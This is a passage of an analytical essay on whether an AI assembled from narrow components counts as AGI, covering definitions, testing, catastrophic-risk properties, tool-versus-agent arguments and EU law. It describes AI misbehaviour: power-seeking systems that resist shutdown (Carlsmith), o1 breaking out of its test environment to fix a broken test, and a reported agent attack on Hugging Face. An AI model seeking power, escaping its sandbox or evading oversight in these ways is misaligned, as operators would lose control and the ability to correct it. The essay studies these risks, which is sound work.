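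For the example system, the argument is mostly about the meaning of "general". If the word means as broad as a human, the definitions set the same criteria for the system whether or not humans are called general. If it means unlimited, no person or machine will ever be general. The builder could then truthfully deny having made an AGI, but so could the builder of a machine that could do everything a person can.

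Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do and can fill gaps where people have no ability. They expect specialised systems to beat general ones, because a system that concentrates on fewer tasks can put all its resources into them. This favours the builder's method of using specialists, but the example system cannot adapt, so the extended system would be a much better candidate.

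### Human tests taken by machines

A person who does well on an intelligence test can usually do many things that were not on it. Psychologists rely on this, but it may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a computer containing only algorithms for common test questions might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Chollet gives a real example, the 1960s program ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. He argues that in such cases the developers have solved the test, because they worked out the method and wrote it into the program.

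Assembled systems are especially prone to this problem. Suppose people's scores on a memory test have a correlation of 0.6 with their skill at some untested job. Someone two standard deviations above average on the test should then be about 1.2 standard deviations above average at the job. Among assembled systems whose components vary independently, the correlation will be zero if the test and the job use different components, so the same high score would give no information about skill at the job.

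To make it harder for developers to prepare a component for each question, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of relying on fixed lists of questions. Testers can rephrase the questions or use new ones, and a system that passes the published examples has not necessarily passed the task. Developers could still prepare a component for each type of task.

Chollet would go further and leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing. He argues that an efficient learner should be able to develop these, and that developers can supply them through training. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points in the exam, so by his reasoning about half of its score may mainly show how much it had already been taught. The long-term storage points are harder to prepare for, because the system has to remember things that happen after its developers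 have finished building it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed their own list of human cognitive abilities for testing AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition or reliably compare machines with people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that most of the debate about AGI has not drawn on research on human testing, which has its own definition of general intelligence. A better list of human abilities would help testers notice what an assembled system lacks, but they would still need to find out whether success on each item predicts success beyond that item.

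### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who announce that AGI has arrived often disagree with their critics more about the definition than about what current systems can do. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two such claims, one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023 and one by Chen and colleagues in 2026. They reply to the second that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They illustrate this with Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. To pass, the machine must adapt to a new place and have a body, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a body.

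The LessWrong post *AGI is Here* called the models of early 2026 a minimum viable AGI, using a low threshold for breadth. Its critics required either the ability to do every computer task that a typical person can do or the ability to keep learning. A milder version of the post's claim fits the grid of levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that systems of about 2024 already counted as "Emerging AGI", but that no general system had yet reached the Competent level. People could therefore use the same grid and still disagree about whether AGI arrived years ago or has yet to arrive.

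Gary Marcus, who criticised the secrecy around GPT-6 Astra, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his 2022 definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Reliability is an extra condition, so a system might do every kind of task a person can and still fail this definition because it makes strange mistakes that no person would make.

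Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which varied with the harness, are relevant to Chollet's definition because they show that an AI system can learn some unfamiliar games efficiently. They do not show whether the system remembers last month's conversations or outperforms people at most paid work, so they do not prove AGI under the exam or OpenAI's charter.

Whether the example system counts as an AGI depends on the same choice of definition. If a language model with no lasting memory is already an AGI, the example system should count as one too, provided it covers as many tasks equally well. Someone who rejects the model because it cannot keep learning has the same reason to reject the example system, but should reconsider if the company adds a component that can learn.

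## Which differences matter for catastrophic risk and for the law

A regulator deciding what to do about the example system could not wait for everyone to agree on a definition of AGI. Line 5 of the objection seems to make waiting unnecessary. According to line 5, an AGI is dangerous because of what it can do, so a system with the same abilities is just as dangerous, whatever its makers call the parts. To test that claim, we need to separate the things people fear about an AGI and ask which of them come from its generality.

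### Four properties behind the danger

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines how AI systems might permanently take power away from people. He bases his argument on three more specific properties instead of using AGI as the threshold. He complains that people use the term "AGI" in several senses, and that the usual contrast with narrow AI confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them.

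He calls the first "advanced capability". A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at at least some of the tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together. The second property, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it chose the plan to advance an objective.

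The third property is strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world covers what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. As a rough test, the system should be able to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could. It must also use that knowledge when it plans. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it fails this test because it models only the game of Go. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses strategic awareness alongside situational awareness, a related condition in which an AI knows that it is an AI and whether it is still in training.

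Carlsmith worries about systems that both plan and understand what power would do for their plans, because power helps with almost any objective. Such a system has a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tries to take it back. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. An AI that doesn't seek power could also do great harm, but he expects that harm to be easier to contain.

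A dangerous system also needs some way to act. Carlsmith leaves this out of his definition because a system that can only answer questions may still plan. He discusses it as something operators can control, for example by keeping a computer off the internet. It is still worth treating as a fourth property, because giving a harmless system new ways to act can make it dangerous even if its skills stay the same.

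Two imaginary systems show how little of this depends on generality. The first answers questions on a single computer with no network connection. It is as good as an average adult at every cognitive task, including learning new subjects. A clerk reads its answers and decides what to do with them. This system is an AGI by the working definition, but it poses little danger because it has no harmful goals and can affect the world only through the clerk. Generality alone is therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe.

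The second system designs pathogens better than any virologist. It cannot hold a conversation, plan a route or play chess, and no definition of AGI would include it. But someone with a laboratory and bad intentions might use it to kill millions of people, so generality is not necessary for catastrophic risk either. Carlsmith's examples of what specialised systems could do include designing a new virus, hacking skilfully while copying themselves from computer to computer, and controlling automated weapons.

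The pathogen-design AI has no goals and no concept of power. The person using it supplies both, just as the people behind Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied all of its strategy. This danger could arrive before an AI that seeks power for itself, because it requires less of the AI. It may also be easier to detect. Human plotters have to communicate, buy equipment and move money, and each can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

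### Which of the four an assembled system can lack

Suppose again that each of the example system's components performs its task as well as a skilled person. The system then lacks advanced capability. Adding a superhuman chess program would not change that, because winning at chess brings nobody much power. But if the company improved the price-forecasting program until it beat every human trader, the system would have an ability that could make its owner enormously rich. The system would be no more general than before, since it would still do the same twenty kinds of work.

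Whether the system plans depends on the coordinator. A dispatcher that matches requests to a fixed list doesn't plan, but a coordinator that works out how to get samples to Osaka and then calls one component after another to do it arguably does. Carlsmith counts planning that begins with a request and ends with the result, so the coordinator doesn't need a standing goal.

He also shows why checking the parts can't settle the matter. A company might replace its chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts what each would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. None of these programs individually has the goal of making the company rich within the law, but the company designed them to achieve it together.

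Separating the components makes the most interesting difference to strategic awareness. The translator may have learned from internet text that companies own computers and that computers have off switches. Carlsmith notes that this sort of training is poorly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its situation. But for his purposes, the translator's knowledge matters only if the planner uses it, and in the example system the coordinator sends the translator only text to translate, so the knowledge stays separate from the planning. If the coordinator could send any question to any component, a single message could make that knowledge available to the planner.

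Access is the easiest property to withhold or restore. The example system returns a schedule and a letter, and somebody at the hospital books the flights. The system could book them itself if it had a payment card and a connection to the airline's website, which would take an afternoon to add.

| System | General | Power-giving ability | Plans | Understands power | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
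| Offline question-answerer | Yes | No | If asked | As an average adult does | Through the clerk |
| Pathogen designer | No | Yes | No | No | Through a laboratory |
| Example system, fixed-list dispatcher | Disputed | No | No | No | Through hospital staff |
| Same components, planning coordinator, standing goal and payment card | Disputed | Perhaps in combination | Yes | If the coordinator does | Yes |

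Line 5 is therefore half right. Calling a system "narrow" does not make it less dangerous, as the pathogen designer shows. But two systems with the same skills can differ in their goals, what their planners know and what they can access. The critic overlooks these differences by assuming that all the danger lies in what a system can do when asked.

### How much separation helps

The builder's strongest argument is that separate parts make the other properties easier to control. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks a system skilled at one kind of medical research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He also thinks operators can more easily control a system's abilities when its internal settings stay fixed, as they do in every component of the example system.

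Keeping tasks short also helps, because a planner that has to finish within an hour has little reason to gather resources that would pay off next year. This protection weakens as systems improve, since a very capable one could do a lot in an hour. People also want long jobs done, such as running a factory, and will be tempted to hand over the whole job.

Engineers made bridges and aeroplanes reliable partly by designing them piece by piece, on principles they understood. Carlsmith points out that developers lose this advantage when they train a large network and then study the result. Developers who assemble a system from components keep some of it. They design the connections, but they have usually trained the components, and may understand a component no better than a large general model. They can still replace a component that misbehaves, or limit the information it receives.

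Separate parts can also check one another, and Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for this. Suppose two reviewing programs each catch 90% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a plan only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same plans, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on nearly the same data, may share far more mistakes than their operator believes. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The report implies that operators cannot assume agents will stay separate merely because they run separately.

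Drexler is frank about what could go wrong with his own proposal, and lists five kinds of risk from AI services:

- People could use them to build the dangerous general agents that the services were meant to make unnecessary.
- They could make malicious people more powerful.
- They could disrupt employment, privacy, business or military security, even when nobody intends harm.
- They could please people while harming them, as addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles already do.
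- Services connected to one another could start to behave like an agent that nobody planned.

Only the last of these requires the separation between services to fail. The middle three could happen even if every service did exactly what its maker intended, and managing the connections between services carefully would not prevent them. Drexler also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build an AGI agent eventually unless others actively prevent it.

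One of his examples needs no general agent. Someone gives a system that learns by trial and reward access to the internet and tells it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The boundaries between services give engineers places to put controls, but Drexler accepts that people can remove those boundaries.

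### Tools and agents

An older version of the builder's proposal concerned what an AI does with its plans rather than how many parts it has. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It argued that the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays them, and he can ignore them or ask for others.

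Karnofsky described the difference as two instructions. Both kinds of program begin by finding the action A that scores highest on some measure P, given the data D:

A* = the action A for which P(A, D) is largest.

A tool then displays A* with an explanation of its likely results, while an agent carries it out. Because programmers can usually separate the two steps, he thought they could have an AGI that ran only as a tool, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and much safer. His tool could be completely general. As with the offline question-answerer, he was relying on the difference between being able to do something and doing it.

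The institute's answer focused on the step that looks harmless, finding a plan to display. No program can score every possible action for a hard problem, so the plan it displays depends on how it searches, and a search powerful enough to be useful may turn up plans that its users would hate. Explaining the plan is just as difficult. Someone who asked why the chess computer Deep Blue had selected a pawn move would get a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a medical tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, doctors might have no way to check that the protein would fold into the right shape.

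Asking for clearer explanations creates a new problem, because the programmer has to define a good explanation. Scoring a tool on how much people like its explanations can reward misleading ones, while scoring it only on how accurately people understand the plan allows it to recommend something terrible as long as it describes the plan well. This reply does little to weaken the Osaka case, because the hospital can check a flight schedule against the airline's timetable. It matters much more for the ambitious work that people want from advanced AI, where checking an answer may be nearly as hard as finding it.

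The reply also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. It argued that people notice the programs that consult them and forget the far larger number that act without doing so. For example, a computer rearranges its memory without the user's permission, and a car changes its fuel mixture without the driver's approval.

*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that holds even if the tool is perfectly honest. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool, which is clever and might be made cleverer. The best plan may well be to let the tool do the work itself.

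The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would make people follow that advice. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the time, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a shipment takes ten minutes to arrange, five for the software's work and five for a clerk's approval. If the software becomes ten times faster, the job takes five and a half minutes, and the clerk's share of the time rises from half to 91%. The job can never take less than five minutes while she has to approve it, so keeping her in the process looks less worthwhile as the software improves. Branwen notes that in high-frequency trading, a firm that kept a person in every decision would quickly lose to firms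 that did not.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the computers did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Supervisors who rarely find an error lose the skill to find one, so a clerk who approves everything provides much less safety than one would expect from an organisation chart.

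His other argument is that agents make better thinkers, because they can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to spend on a problem. He offers a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can use any strategy a tool can, and its best strategy must be at least as good as the tool's.

The proof is correct, but it concerns the best possible agent, which developers may never find. Branwen acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also does not cover safety, since "good" here means good at the task.

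Some people who accept that agents are useful still doubt that the intelligence has to come from them. They expect most of it to be in very large models trained to predict fixed collections of data, with a much smaller program using the model to get things done. This is a plausible description of many assembled systems, but it should give their builders little reassurance. The predictor looks like a tool when considered alone, but combined with the program that uses it, it looks like an agent. People can tell what the system will do only by considering the two together.

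The boundary can be wider still when a tool has many users. Branwen observes that Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. A popular tool affects the world through its users, whether or not it directly controls a vehicle. This also counts against the offline question-answerer if it has a hundred million users instead of one clerk.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) gave up his earlier idea that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts were not worried. He changed his mind after getting to know the field better. But his forecast was partly right. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* attributes ChatGPT's skill at interpreting instructions to its training in imitating human language. Such a model can be broad and still do nothing until somebody types a question,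 much as Karnofsky had hoped.

Developers then turned such models into agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that they do so because customers want agents and it makes business sense. It also describes OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and argues that training on harder problems tends to make AI systems take more initiative whether or not developers ask for it. Even if that last claim is too strong, commercial pressure alone is a problem for the company building the example system. It can sell the system without a standing goal, but it has to expect that a customer will pay for one or a rival will offer one.

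### Proposals to build only narrow AI

Some people want a much firmer barrier than a company's design choices. They argue that humanity should not build an AGI until somebody can prove that it will share human values, and should work instead on powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think AlphaFold will never try to protect itself or gain power, because it does not need a model of the world that includes itself. They say that many such systems together could cure diseases and automate production, and that the collection, though weaker than a self-improving AGI, would be worth far more than an AGI that nobody controls.

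A supporter of this proposal compares AGI to stem cells, which can turn into other types of cell but are especially likely to become cancerous. The body therefore commits nearly every cell to one job early in life. The supporter says an adult has more than 30 trillion cells but only about 200,000 stem cells, or one for every 150 million others. That stem cell count fits blood-forming stem cells but leaves out those in the gut, skin and elsewhere, so the true ratio is less extreme.

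A more serious weakness is that the comparison describes the parts but leaves out the whole they form. A person consists almost entirely of specialised cells. No neuron can draft a contract or want a promotion, but a person can do both. Cells committed to a single job can therefore form a general intelligence with goals of its own.

The proposal does not depend on the comparison. Its supporters recognise that interacting narrow systems might together form something like an AGI, and they want no system "or set of systems" to combine planning with strategic awareness. Assembling permitted parts would therefore not get around their rule, but it would get around a simpler rule that only required each product to be narrow. The simpler rule is easier to write into law and much easier to inspect. To enforce the stronger rule, an inspector would have to know what customers connect after buying the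 products, and a network that nobody designed as a whole might never become a finished system that could be inspected.

The test in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is harder to evade because it targets the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. With a standing goal, the example system would be strong in all three. An inspector would catch the change by applying the test to the assembled system, but not by applying it to the twenty programs separately.

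Aguirre also proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. These limits are useful against systems assembled from narrow components if they apply to the total, because someone can count the machines that twenty programs use for one job. They would do little about the pathogen designer. It is intelligent in one field but has no generality or autonomy, so by Aguirre's three properties alone it is among the least troubling systems. A law against AGI therefore cannot replace laws about particular dangers.

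### Where European law draws the line

Legislators must define terms clearly even when the things they cover form a continuum. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that "is based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes.

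The second definition favours the builder. The example system serves many purposes, but a translator, a chess program and a route planner are not general-purpose models. If the coordinator is also narrow, the system is not based on any general-purpose model, and it falls outside both definitions however much it can do. A critic could argue that the twenty programs and the coordinator together are one model, since the Act does not define "model" on its own. That reading would be natural for a single network trained to send its inputs to different internal experts, but it is strained for twenty programs that engineers trained separately and joined with ordinary code.

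In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that add a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only an indication. For example, the guidelines say that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations just to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold tenfold, because it does only a narrow set of tasks. The developer of a large translation model could make the same argument.

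The count applies to each model separately, so if the company trained each of its twenty components with 9 × 10²² operations, every one would be below the figure of 10²³, although the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴, or eighteen times the figure. There is no important difference between a model trained with slightly less than 10²³ operations and one trained with slightly more. The Commission needed only a figure that a developer could estimate before releasing a model, and the amount of computing serves that purpose far better than an argument about the nature of intelligence.

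The system's legal position changes if the company uses a large language model as its coordinator, as a real company probably would. That model is likely to be general-purpose, which makes the assembled system general-purpose too. The model's provider must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. European law is consistent with Soares's dilemma here, because these duties apply to the one part of the system that is already general.

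Falling outside these definitions does not put a system outside the Act. Some duties depend on what people use an AI system for and not on how general it is:

- The Act prohibits certain practices outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm.
- A component that reads medical scans will usually count as high-risk, because European law on medical devices already requires an outside body to assess such software. So will systems that help to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.
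- A company that offers a system for conversation has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

The maker of the example system sold it for paperwork. If a hospital used it for one of the high-risk purposes instead, the hospital could take on the legal duties of a provider. This rule suits assembled systems well because it depends on how a system is used, regardless of how many parts it has.

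The Act deals less well with the pathogen designer. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover a narrow model, however dangerous it is and however much computing went into it. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Criminal law and the rules on biological weapons and laboratories would still apply to the people involved, but European AI law would not require the model's developer to test it for this danger, whereas it does require such testing from developers of the largest language models.

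### A contract that depended on the word

For years, whether a system counted as AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors. Their agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to valuable technology by classifying it as AGI.

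The companies changed this in October 2025, when they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed the declaration. The companies had rewritten their agreement before, so these terms may not be final.

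If the panel had used the definition in OpenAI's charter, it might have changed its answer once someone connected some existing components and gave the coordinator a standing goal, but the pathogen designer could never have triggered the clause. A different answer would have changed who owed money to whom.
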